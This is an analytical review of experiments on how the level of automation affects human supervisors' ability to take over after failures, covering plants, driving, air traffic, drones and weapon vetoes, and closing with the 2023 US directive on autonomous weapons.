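If supervisors are likely to take over badly, a designer can leave more of the task with them from the start. This usually makes routine work worse or more expensive, because companies install automation where it outperforms people or costs less. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails, and on how much worse people respond to a failure when the machine has been doing more of the work. Since the early 1990s, experimenters have tried to measure this effect on people's responses by varying the degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does.

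### An expert system that fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran the best-known experiment of this kind. People made decisions in a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to the facts of a case. The expert system then failed and they had to decide unaided. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, describes the five levels of control that Endsley and Kiris compared:

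| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Suggests | Decides and acts |
| Consensual AI | Decides and acts | Agrees to the action |
| Monitored AI | Decides and acts | Can only veto |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Nothing |

The consensual and monitored levels resemble the approval and veto that some weapon supervisors have.

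After the failure, decisions were slower where situation awareness was low. Recovery and awareness both tended to worsen as the level of automation rose. Gawron reproduces a graph in which the share of correct responses was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation, but she does not specify whether the responses were navigation decisions or answers to questions about the situation. Willems and Heiney (2002), in the FAA report *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, draw the practical lesson that people at the lower levels of automation stayed involved in the decisions and were better able to do the task by hand.

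Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who has to choose a route weighs the alternatives and remembers why one is better, while someone watching a program choose can see the same facts without doing that. The pattern of errors gives this explanation some support. According to *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), which applies the idea to cars, a passive supervisor can remain aware of basic information but understand less of what is changing. If people had stopped looking, they should have missed the basic information too. Workload did not vary consistently with the level of automation, so overload is an unlikely explanation.

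But the experiment varied who made the decisions, which changed more than how passive people were. People under full automation also had less recent practice at deciding and had to switch to a different job when the system failed, either of which could slow a decision. A more direct test would keep the system in charge throughout but ask half of the participants to commit to their own choice before seeing the system's. If passive processing is the cause, those participants should recover almost as well as people who had been in control.

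### Planning ahead and acting now

Endsley's next major experiment, with David Kaber, complicated this explanation. It divided control into four jobs: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Ten levels of automation gave these jobs to the person, the computer or both. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* describes how 30 students had to eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen. The boxes arrived too fast for anyone to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. In some ten-minute trials the automation failed three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute each time. In others the screen froze while students answered questions about the situation.

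While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels where the computer only helped carry out their decisions. One of these levels, called batch processing, let students queue up several boxes for the computer to eliminate. When the automation failed, students who had been using batch processing or another level that allowed queuing took longer to recover and then dealt with fewer boxes. Students who had still been selecting boxes one at a time recovered better.

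Students who were queuing boxes were planning several moves ahead. Kaber and Endsley suggest that they were concentrating on future boxes and so ignored the current state of the screen, including the failure. A person can therefore be busy with a task and still be out of the loop when a failure occurs.

The results for situation awareness are also hard to reconcile with the navigation experiment. At several high levels of automation, students no longer had to choose a strategy alone. They understood the situation better at these levels, probably because they had more time to look at the boxes. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber report lower workload and higher awareness when the computer took part in choosing, but worse recovery when it carried out the choice. Good awareness therefore did not guarantee a good recovery,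 and a designer who tests only awareness could approve a system that supervisors cannot take over quickly.

### The trade-off across 18 experiments

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined these two studies with 16 others in a meta-analysis. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages of the work or did more within a stage. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The experiments measured different things, such as the time to identify a fault or the error in a tracking task, so Onnasch and colleagues compared rankings. Their statistic, Kendall's tau, is 1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher score and −1 if every increase goes with a lower one.

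| What the experiments measured | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | 16 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance but worsen performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues compare this to felling trees, where taller trees fall farther, and researchers now call it the lumberjack effect. Performance after a breakdown seemed most likely to suffer when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. For example, a program that suggests a diagnosis leaves the doctor to work out a treatment. A program that also recommends the treatment can take over that reasoning, and the doctor may have to start from the beginning if it fails.

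The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is much stronger than the evidence that it harms awareness and performance during breakdowns. Of the nine experiments on breakdowns, five found worse performance with more automation, three found little or no relationship, and one found an improvement. The significance tests were one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The results for breakdowns (p = 0.03) and awareness (p = 0.05) would both miss the usual threshold in a two-tailed test. Endsley's experiments also produced conflicting results for awareness, with a tau of −0.84 in the navigation task and 0.60 in the task with the boxes.

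The location of the boundary is even less certain. It comes from a pattern that Onnasch and colleagues noticed across a small set of experiments, and in Kaber and Endsley's experiment, recovery depended more on who carried out the actions than on who chose them. Designers can reasonably treat automating the choice of action as a warning sign, but the evidence does not show that a system is safe if it leaves that choice to the human.

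Rankings also don't show how much worse people become. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) gives some idea for one task, using an experiment at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. Sixteen of the laboratory's staff ran a simulated chemical plant, trying to keep seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits. Only four had worked in process control before, but everyone first had to run the plant for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. Each person then used four arrangements on each of four days. In the intermediate arrangement, the computer proposed corrections and the operator confirmed or dismissed them. In the adaptable one, operators chose which sections of the plant to automate. Occasionally a customer changed an order, or a fault occurred, such as a pump losing flow without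 explicit warning. The table gives the average number of seconds per minute that something was out of limits.

| Arrangement | Ordinary minute | Minute after a changed order took effect | Minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

After a fault, the order reverses almost exactly. People supervising the fully automatic plant let it run outside its limits for nearly three times as long as people running it by hand, and had about twice as many safety shutdowns.

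Part of this difference arose because operators had to switch an automatically controlled pump to manual before they could adjust its flow, and not from their state of mind. Measured awareness hardly differed. When the simulation froze and operators had to identify which quantities were out of limits, their average scores ranged from 6.83 to 6.95 out of 7, with the lowest under manual control. The question was too easy to reveal much, because the right answer was usually that nothing was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that automatic control made recovery much worse, but not that lost awareness was the cause.

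These figures also allow a rough estimate of when the automation is worth having. In an ordinary minute, full automation saves 5.9 − 0.2 = 5.7 seconds out of limits. In the minute after a fault, it costs 16.7 − 5.8 = 10.9. If *p* is the share of minutes with a fault, automation reduces the total as long as

5.7(1 − *p*) > 10.9*p*

or *p* is less than about 34%. No working plant has faults that often. But the calculation treats every second out of limits as equally harmful. If a second after a fault does 100 times as much damage, the limit falls to about 0.5%, or one fault every three hours or so. Full automation would still be the better choice in most plants. Leaving more of the task to the human makes sense mainly where a badly handled failure is catastrophic, or where people do the routine work nearly as well as the machine.

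### Professional operators and the lumberjack effect

Most of this evidence comes from students or office staff doing simplified tasks for a few hours. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in realistic plant simulations and did not find it. They concluded that the laboratory results may not apply to complex work.

They might not, because a professional operator knows the plant well, works in a crew, and has many other displays and duties that reveal its condition even when one function is automatic. Automating that function may remove only a small part of what keeps the operator informed. In the box task, by contrast, a student who stopped choosing boxes had almost nothing left to do.

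Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the lumberjack effect. They questioned the kind of automation Jamieson and Skraaning chose and how they assessed situation awareness. They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance and may have been too small to detect an effect. Routine performance matters here because the lumberjack effect is a claim that more automation improves it but worsens performance when the automation fails. If the more automated version of a plant gives operators no real help in normal running, there is no reason to expect them to depend on it, or to perform worse when it fails.

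A small study that finds no effect is weak evidence against that effect. But nine laboratory experiments with mixed results are also not a strong reason to expect the effect in a control room.

Part of the disagreement is about whether experiments can predict performance in reasonably complex systems. In a reply to Kaber about levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that they can, though they accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies by reasonable criteria. They hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, with behaviour that emerges from the whole. They would rather study such systems directly and draw design principles from what they find. On this view, even a clear trade-off in one control room would not show that the same trade-off holds in another.

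Data from professionals can support both sides, as in a study of air traffic controllers by Willems and Heiney. They had 16 certified controllers direct simulated traffic on operational equipment, using paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or a tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out solutions. More automation increased the controllers' workload and generally lowered their situation awareness, though awareness was worst with the electronic strips on some measures. But where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated it better with more automation. The controllers had never used the tool before, which may explain the extra workload. The experiment varied traffic, automation and the controller's position but not failure, so it doesn't show how well controllers perform when the automation fails.

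To settle the dispute, researchers would need to run professional crews through the same unannounced failure at three or more degrees of automation, with at least one on each side of the point where the machine starts choosing actions. They would have to show that the automation improved routine performance, and score the response to the failure by criteria that both camps accepted beforehand. Each crew should face the critical failure only once, since a second would no longer surprise them, so the trial would need many crews. Comparing just two groups would take about 26 crews in each for an 80% chance of detecting a large difference (0.8 standard deviations), and about 64 for a medium one (0.5). Few plants have that many crews, so several would have to pool their results. Both camps should also agree on the smallest difference that would matter in practice, because otherwise a result near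 zero could be read as support for either view.

Until somebody runs such a trial, an operator of a particular system has little choice but to test that system. The test will measure how large the trade-off is if Wickens and Onnasch are right, and no general result could have replaced the test if Jamieson and Skraaning are right.

### Returning to manual control at intervals

Bainbridge wanted operators to spend a short part of each shift in manual control, mainly to preserve their skill. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether this would also make them better supervisors. They used the flight simulation from Parasuraman's complacency experiments, in which an automatic system managed the engine gauges. Partway through, some participants took over the gauges for ten minutes and then handed them back. They then caught significantly more of the system's failures than people who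 had supervised it throughout. Performance improved whether everybody in the group took a turn or only those who had been monitoring poorly, so a system could reserve manual control for people who seem to need it.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites this experiment as evidence that people cannot simply forget about a task once a machine does all of it. In the paper's own experiment, people responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

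It is less clear why the manual spell helped. It may have revived attention, shown people what the gauges looked like when something was wrong, or just reminded them that the gauges mattered. If the reminder was what helped, a simpler prompt might work as well, though attention reminders did not stop drivers from crashing on the Volvo test track. The experiment lasted only an hour and a half, too short to establish how often someone on an eight-hour shift would need a manual spell.

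Kaber's doctoral research was less encouraging. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people did a control task while watching a gauge, and the automation ran for anywhere from none to all of the time. The split between manual and automated control mainly affected workload and how well people watched the gauge. It had little effect on situation awareness or performance of the main task compared with the level of automation. Both findings can be true, since Parasuraman and colleagues counted missed automation failures and Kaber measured how well people did the work and understood it. Together they suggest that periods of manual control make people check more but don't necessarily improve their understanding.

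The machine's advantage disappears during each manual spell. At the rates in the Idaho experiment, ten minutes of manual control per hour would add 57 seconds out of limits to every hour of normal running. Each spell also begins with a takeover, so a car journey that would otherwise have no handovers could have several, each followed by some seconds of unsteady steering. Designers can schedule the handovers for quiet stretches of road, but the driver then gets little practice at anything difficult.

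Letting operators decide when to take a turn avoids badly timed handovers but gives them another decision to make. Willems and Heiney cite an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people made more errors in their other manual tasks if they had to switch on automation themselves when their workload unexpectedly rose. In the adaptable arrangement, the Idaho operators could divide the work as they liked. They rated it the least complex and most stable of the four arrangements, but after a fault they did much worse with it than with manual control. People seem likely to choose the division that makes ordinary work comfortable, and that may be close to full automation.

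### Stopping at an intermediate level

A permanent division of the work avoids repeated handovers. The intermediate arrangement at Idaho did nearly as well as manual control after a fault, with the plant out of limits for 7.0 seconds compared with 5.8 under manual control, and far better in an ordinary minute. After an order change, however, the plant was out of limits for 6.7 seconds in the minute after production resumed, compared with 1.0 under full automation. The operator had to read and confirm each suggestion, which is slow when several adjustments are due at once. Operators also rated their workload higher under this arrangement than under any other except manual control.

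Endsley and Kaber found that people performed significantly worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. Willems and Heiney describe the likely reason in air traffic control. A controller who receives advice has the extra task of comparing it with their own plan and deciding which is better, which takes time, particularly if the advice is ambiguous.

"Intermediate" is also too vague a recommendation. Batch processing counts as a low to intermediate level, and it produced some of the best routine performance and some of the worst recoveries in the same experiment. Making people carry out actions one at a time, rather than queue them in advance, seems to have helped in that task. A designer who wants that benefit has to give up the efficiency of queuing, and the loss will be greatest in fast work, where automation is most useful.

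Confirming a suggestion can also turn into a habit. The Idaho operators could have accepted every proposal without thinking, and their good results after faults suggest that most did not. But their runs lasted 20 minutes and had two faults each. Someone who has confirmed thousands of correct suggestions over several months may accept the next one without thinking about it.

### Making the machine the backup

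The most radical alternative is to let the person do the task and have the machine step in when the person fails. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology that compared this arrangement with supervised automation. Ninety-one students used a desktop simulator for less than three minutes while doing a number-memory task on a laptop beside it. Some supervised a car that drove itself at 70 km/h, some drove with no automation, and the rest drove with a backup that used an eye tracker to detect distraction. In one version, the backup took over the steering and gradually slowed the car whenever the driver had looked away for too long. In the other, it did so only if the car was also about to leave its course or hit something.

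People were less visually distracted when they had to drive. Those supervising the automation were distracted 75% of the time, compared with 54% for drivers with a backup and 53% for drivers with no automation.

During the drive, a fallen tree appeared about five seconds ahead, and later a stalled motorcycle appeared about two seconds ahead. The automation would run into both, simulating an unannounced detection failure. Supervisors neither steered nor braked in 16 of 52 encounters. The experimenter observed that drivers with the backup failed to notice an obstacle or try to avoid it in only 3 of 102 encounters. Cabrall and colleagues take this as evidence that the backup reduces complacency.

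Drivers with a backup nevertheless hit an obstacle 45 times, while the 12 drivers with no automation never did. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 37 of the 45 collisions to artefacts of the experiment. Eighteen of these followed malfunctions that left the wrong party in control. In the other 19, the driver tried to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the machine. Even so, those 19 show a danger in the arrangement itself. Because of a programming error, the system counted drivers as attentive only after they had watched the road for four seconds, instead of the intended two. A distracted driver who looked up when the motorcycle appeared had two seconds, so even the intended delay would have used up all the time available.

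The version that also considered the car's course intervened much less, running the car for 17% of the time instead of 56%, and drivers liked it better. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that this did not make driving less safe, based on how long cars spent off the road and how safe drivers thought they had been. But drivers with this version hit an obstacle in 33 of 50 possible encounters, compared with 12 of 52 for the version that responded to distraction alone. This comparison is unfair because cars with the distraction-only version often slowed down. They covered an average of 1.9 km in the measured part of the drive, and the motorcycle was roughly 2.3 km along the route at 70 km/h, so some of these drivers may never have reached it.

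A better backup would give way as soon as the driver steered or braked firmly. That would have helped the 19 drivers, but it would also let a startled driver override a correct manoeuvre. The designer has to decide whether the driver or the backup has the final say in the last two seconds. Designers of other systems with a human supervisor have to make the same choice between human and machine.

The backup also lacks most of what people want from automation. Drivers with it scored 36% on the number task, compared with 74% for those supervising, and had to work harder to keep up their speed. It is no substitute for Level 3 for a car buyer who wants to read on the motorway. It suits tasks that people do well most of the time, where the danger comes from occasional lapses that the machine can reliably recognise. Tasks that are too fast for a person are unsuitable because the backup requires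 the human to be in control.

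## Experiments with supervisors of missiles, drones and targeting aids

A computer usually flies the missile or drone, while a human supervisor redirects it, approves attacks or calls them off. Experimenters have therefore mostly scored decisions, such as whether a drone attacked the wrong target, and have seldom timed how quickly supervisors stepped in. Many also had each person watch several weapons at once, which drivers and pilots don't have to do.

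### How many systems one person can supervise

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel monitor 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. The participants had to reassign missiles to urgent new targets while doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three objective measures, and their situation awareness fell. Cummings and Guerlain did not test any number between 12 and 16, so the limit for this task could be anywhere in that range. They noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers, who do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

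They also suggested that performance drops markedly once a supervisor is busy about 70% of the time, a limit that might apply to other systems. Decisions can queue even when a supervisor has 30% of their time free, because they don't arrive at convenient intervals. Suppose they arrive at random, the supervisor handles them in order, and each takes 20 seconds on average. In the simplest model from queueing theory, a decision waits an average of 20 × ρ/(1 − ρ) seconds before the supervisor gets to it, where ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy.

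| Share of time busy | Average wait | Decisions that wait more than 30 s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 s | 24% |
| 70% | 47 s | 45% |
| 90% | 180 s | 77% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a supervisor with time to spare can still miss a short deadline. A supervisor could deal with the most urgent decisions first, but would have to notice them.

In a simulation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which each person supervised four armed drones, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, measured how long drones waited for attention they needed. Loss of situation awareness, in which operators failed to notice that a drone needed them, accounted for 63% of the waiting time in an easier session and 72% in a harder one. Queueing behind another task accounted for only 5% and 11%. In a typical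 case, a drone circled its target because the operator had forgotten to arm and fire its weapon. The researchers counted a wait as queueing only if the operator turned to the drone straight after finishing something else, so they may have counted some deliberate delays as lost awareness. Even so, a limit on drones per operator based only on how busy people are would probably be too high.

Some overloaded operators in this simulation coped by ignoring part of the job. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, missed six targets, sent one drone through a danger area and left another circling for nearly five minutes. Concentrating on fewer drones worked better for hitting targets on schedule. That strategy would be dangerous if the neglected drones could fire without approval, because nobody would be checking them.

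The limit also depends on what supervising involves. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, worked with experienced military drone operators and concluded that one person could supervise up to 15 drones, in the sense of watching readings such as engine condition for signs of a fault, but could control the missions and cameras of only three.

Porat and colleagues' first study shows how much a display can change such limits. Five reservists started by checking five drones against a paper list. They needed five minutes for each drone and said they could not imagine handling a sixth. The researchers then put all the drones on one screen and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. The time per drone fell to two minutes and stayed there when the number of drones doubled to ten. The reservists now detected most faults within about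 five seconds. But finding a fault's source had originally taken them an average of 13 minutes, and this did not improve. The same five people took part throughout, so practice may explain some of the gain, but it should have helped them find the source too.

How often the computer prompts the operator for a decision may matter as much as the number of vehicles. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cummings and others varied how often an automated planner prompted the operator of several unmanned vehicles to consider a new plan. Frequent prompts could overload the operator and make the whole system perform worse. A faster planner therefore doesn't always help if a person has to review its plans.

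### Approving an attack or vetoing it

Under management by consent, a computer proposes an action and carries it out only if the supervisor approves. Under management by exception, it carries out the action unless the supervisor vetoes it within a limited time. The two modes can produce the same result if the supervisor makes every decision in time. If the supervisor is too late, a proposed attack goes ahead only under management by exception.

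A hypothetical example illustrates the drawbacks of each arrangement. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 attacks, ten of them wrong. The supervisor responds too late to 10% of the right proposals and 10% of the wrong ones. Among the rest, the supervisor accepts all the right ones and fails to recognise a third of the wrong ones.

| | Wrong attacks carried out | Right attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 3 | 99 |
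| Exception | 4 | 0 |

Requiring consent prevents one wrong attack but also 99 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the weapon's purpose, since a lost shot may be harmless in a planned strike but fatal when a missile is approaching. Three wrong attacks happen under either arrangement because the supervisor saw the proposal in time but did not recognise the mistake.

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control in a simulated search for targets with up to four remotely operated vehicles. According to Porat and colleagues, management by consent had clear advantages over the other two. But Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and others found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell also criticise both studies for applying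 a single level of automation to flying, navigation and the mission itself, which makes it hard to tell which part of the work benefited. Together, the two studies give little reason to expect management by consent to produce better decisions in general.

Cummings and Mitchell's paper analyses the same four-drone experiment as the MIT report. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to a timed veto of a lethal action. The 12 participants were students, officer trainees and active-duty military personnel. After at least 90 minutes of training, each spent two half-hour sessions sending drones to destroy air defences. The researchers divided them into four groups of three. One group had a table of the schedule, another had a graphical timeline, and a third had a timeline with predictions of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. All three groups armed and fired the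 weapons themselves. For the fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons, and up to 30 seconds beforehand it displayed a box that let the operator veto the action.

The experiment tested supervision by having commanders take targets off the list. They announced each removal only in a chat window, and the participant had to make sure that no drone attacked the target. This happened about three times in the harder session and twice in the easier one. Participants destroyed eight of these targets, seven of them in the harder session. If every participant had faced every removal, there would have been 36 opportunities for error in the harder session and 24 in the easier one, giving error rates of about 19% and 4%. The true rates may be higher, because there was no opportunity for error if no drone reached the target.

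The veto group had the best understanding of current events, as measured by questions during the mission, but destroyed more wrong targets than the two groups that had a timeline and fired the weapons themselves. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the veto group let the computer fire without checking its targets against the updated list. They therefore doubt that management by exception is suitable for releasing weapons, even though it can improve overall performance. In the summary of their report, Mitchell and colleagues also associate management by exception with more attacks on friendly targets.

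The evidence for this is thin. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and with three people in each, one careless participant could have produced it. The manual group also destroyed more wrong targets than the two middle groups, and they can't have been relying on the computer to fire because they fired themselves. Missing or forgetting a chat message would explain the errors in both groups. The evidence is stronger that people make more of these mistakes when plans change often.

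The experiment also provides little information about how long a veto takes. Cummings and Mitchell counted the wrong attacks that went ahead, but did not report how quickly participants stopped the others. The simulation ran at about four times normal speed, and the paper does not specify whether the 30 seconds were simulated time. If they were, participants had only about 7.5 seconds of real time.

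The group that received suggestions had the lowest scores in the harder session, apparently because they spent too much effort rearranging the schedule and treated distant, uncertain problems as seriously as imminent ones. This does not clearly contradict Ruff's first result either. Cummings and Mitchell describe the arrangement as the closest to consent, but the suggestions were about postponing attacks to spread out the work, so the group was not approving attacks proposed by the computer.

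### Following wrong advice

Automation bias means following a computer's wrong advice without looking for evidence against it, while complacency means checking too seldom. A supervisor who stops reading messages about cancelled targets is complacent. One who reads that a target has been cancelled, but approves the attack because the computer still recommends it, shows automation bias. A reminder to check might help the first supervisor but not the second. Experimenters who record only the final mistake can't distinguish automation bias from complacency. Cummings and Mitchell use both terms for the veto group's errors.

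To isolate the effect of advice, Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared an aid that recommended an identification with one that gave only information about the target's status. People used the aids in an air-defence task, identifying aircraft and deciding whether to engage them. Neither aid was always right. Imperfect recommendations did more harm than imperfect information, according to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007).

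They also describe a more detailed experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, published in 2007. Participants looked at a map of enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. This is a "sensor-to-shooter" task, meaning that it covers the step between detecting a target and attacking it, where armies want to save time. Participants had one of four aids:

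- a list of possible pairings with information such as distances, but no ranking
- a ranked list of all the pairings
- the three best pairings
- only the best pairing

The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. When the advice was right, people chose more accurately, and the improvement was greatest when the aid gave only the best pairing. Correct recommendations also made people decide significantly faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three aids that made recommendations, but not with the unranked list.

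Wrong recommendations did more damage at 80% reliability than at 60%, presumably because people had fewer reasons to doubt the aid. The less reliable aid was not necessarily safer overall, because it was wrong twice as often. The more reliable aid would do more total harm only if each of its wrong recommendations did more than twice as much damage. The experiment tested only two levels of reliability, so it gives little indication of how people would treat an aid that is wrong once in a thousand times.

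Average decision accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a weapons aid. An aid that is 80% reliable gives four right recommendations for every wrong one, so it raises average accuracy unless each wrong one lowers accuracy by more than four times as much as each right one raises it. But an attack on the wrong unit can do far more damage than a slightly better choice of artillery prevents.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can highly automate the gathering and analysis of information if the automation is reliable, but should give people a larger part in decisions about lethal force, including the final say. They mention THAAD, a US system that intercepts ballistic missiles, in which a person controls the launch although the computer does much of the work of choosing an action. Rovira's results only partly support this advice. The participants always made the final choice,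 but they still followed wrong recommendations. Even a ranked list of every option, the mildest form of recommendation, caused this problem. To avoid it, designers would have to withhold the ranking and give up some of the speed and accuracy that good recommendations provide.

If an aid wrongly marks a friendly unit as hostile, using an unranked list to leave the choice of target to a person will not help unless that person has another way to discover the error. Participants in Rovira's task did not face this problem because the map already identified the enemy units.

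### Giving help when the operator falls behind

Adaptive automation adjusts how much help the operator gets during a mission. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested it with 16 people aged 18 to 28, who supervised one drone and one ground vehicle in five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets that appeared in the drone's view for six seconds each, and dealt with obstacles in the ground vehicle's path. They also answered radio calls and pressed a key whenever a unit moved on the map.

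In the adaptive arrangement, a program took over target identification halfway through a mission if the person had noticed fewer than half of the movements. In the static arrangement, it took over at the same point for everyone, regardless of how many they had noticed. The table shows how people performed in the second half of the mission and how they rated their workload afterwards.

| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
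|---|---|---|---|
| Movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Automation clearly improved awareness here, because it took over a job that had been occupying people's attention. The researchers attribute the further gain in the last column to adapting the help to the individual, which is hard to reconcile with their own account of the experiment. Each of the 16 people flew four adaptive missions, and the program came on in 60 of those 64, so the static and adaptive arrangements gave people the same help at the same time in nearly every mission. Leaving out the people who did not receive the help did not change the statistical results. Something other than adaptation probably explains most of the gap between the two columns, though the researchers do not suggest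 what.

In a preliminary experiment with no automation, the 16 participants noticed 35.2% of the movements that happened while they were working on the drone's targets, but only 13.3% of those that happened while the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing. A flashing veto box could likewise distract a supervisor from a change on the map that should prompt a veto.

Parasuraman and colleagues did not test what happens when the identification program makes mistakes. People had more attention to spare when the program was on, but they might have used it for other tasks and accepted whatever the program identified. The experiment therefore supports giving overloaded operators some help, but it does not support relying on them to catch the program's errors.

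### What a timed veto trial would need

None of these results directly measures the chance that a trained operator will stop a wrong attack in time. All come from simulations in which nobody could die. The Navy personnel and the drone reservists had relevant experience, but many of the other participants were students or young volunteers with a few hours' training. Professionals may be better at spotting a suspicious target, and the risk of killing somebody by mistake would probably make them more careful.

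The systems also failed much more often than they should in service. At least one in five recommendations from Rovira's aids was wrong, and roughly one in eight targets in the four-drone simulation was removed from the list. The participants' error rates could therefore be higher than those of operators in service because the participants were inexperienced, or lower because they had recently seen the system fail.

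The experiments date from 1990 to 2016, so they also involve much simpler aids than current AI systems. If a system gives written reasons for choosing a target, those reasons might help an attentive supervisor notice a mistake, or they might make the wrong choice more convincing. Researchers would have to test the specific system to find out which happens more often.

A better trial would use qualified operators and give them a long run of correct proposals before a single wrong one, without warning. The evidence that the target is wrong should reach them through the channels they use in service. Researchers would time the veto both from when that evidence became available and from when the veto box appeared, because the first interval includes the time taken to notice and understand the evidence. They would also count correct attacks that people stopped, since someone who vetoes everything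 would otherwise get a perfect score. Recording what people looked at before deciding would help distinguish complacency from automation bias.

By the 3/n rule, such a trial would need about 300 supervisors to show that they let through fewer than 1% of wrong attacks. Each would face one wrong attack, and all of them would have to stop it. A smaller trial can still reveal a serious problem. If six of 30 supervisors failed to stop the attack, the true failure rate would probably lie between about 10% and 37%, which is precise enough to reject a system that depends on the veto as its main safeguard.

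## Judging whether a human can stop a weapon in time

The US military defines one class of weapon by its operators' ability to stop it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further help once somebody has activated it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has malfunctioned. Typical examples defend ships and bases against missiles and rockets. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, at least 30 countries had such defences by 2016.

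A stop button satisfies this definition only if people can press it soon enough. The directive requires realistic tests, trained operators, and displays that show the system's status and make clear how to switch functions off. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request operator input. But the directive doesn't specify a response time, what share of operators must succeed, or what "unacceptable" means.

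The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), who oversaw the policy's 2023 revision, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it does not require a human to approve each attack, although some officials and commentators cite such a rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) give a five-level scale of human control, slightly modified from one by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. A supervised weapon is at level four, with one step less human control than a weapon that needs approval for each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini want rules that set the level for each use of a weapon according to its task, surroundings and expected performance.

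The directive's current text appears to be the one from 25 January 2023. GlobalSpec, which catalogues technical standards, lists versions from 2012, 2017 and 2023. In July 2026, Tan was still calling for an update to the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the latest version uses "operator" where the old one used "human operator". The change matters little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

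Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks, which involve more missiles than people could handle one by one. The Department of Defense's earlier text allowed such weapons to defend only crewed installations and platforms, and barred them from selecting humans as targets. The 2023 exemption covers only weapons that target equipment, but it also allows them to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. The weapons that leave people the least time to intervene can therefore be developed and fielded without the most senior review, although the testing and training requirements still apply.

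International law sets no minimum time for human intervention. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) calls the outcome a postponement, because Russia blocked formal negotiations and the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

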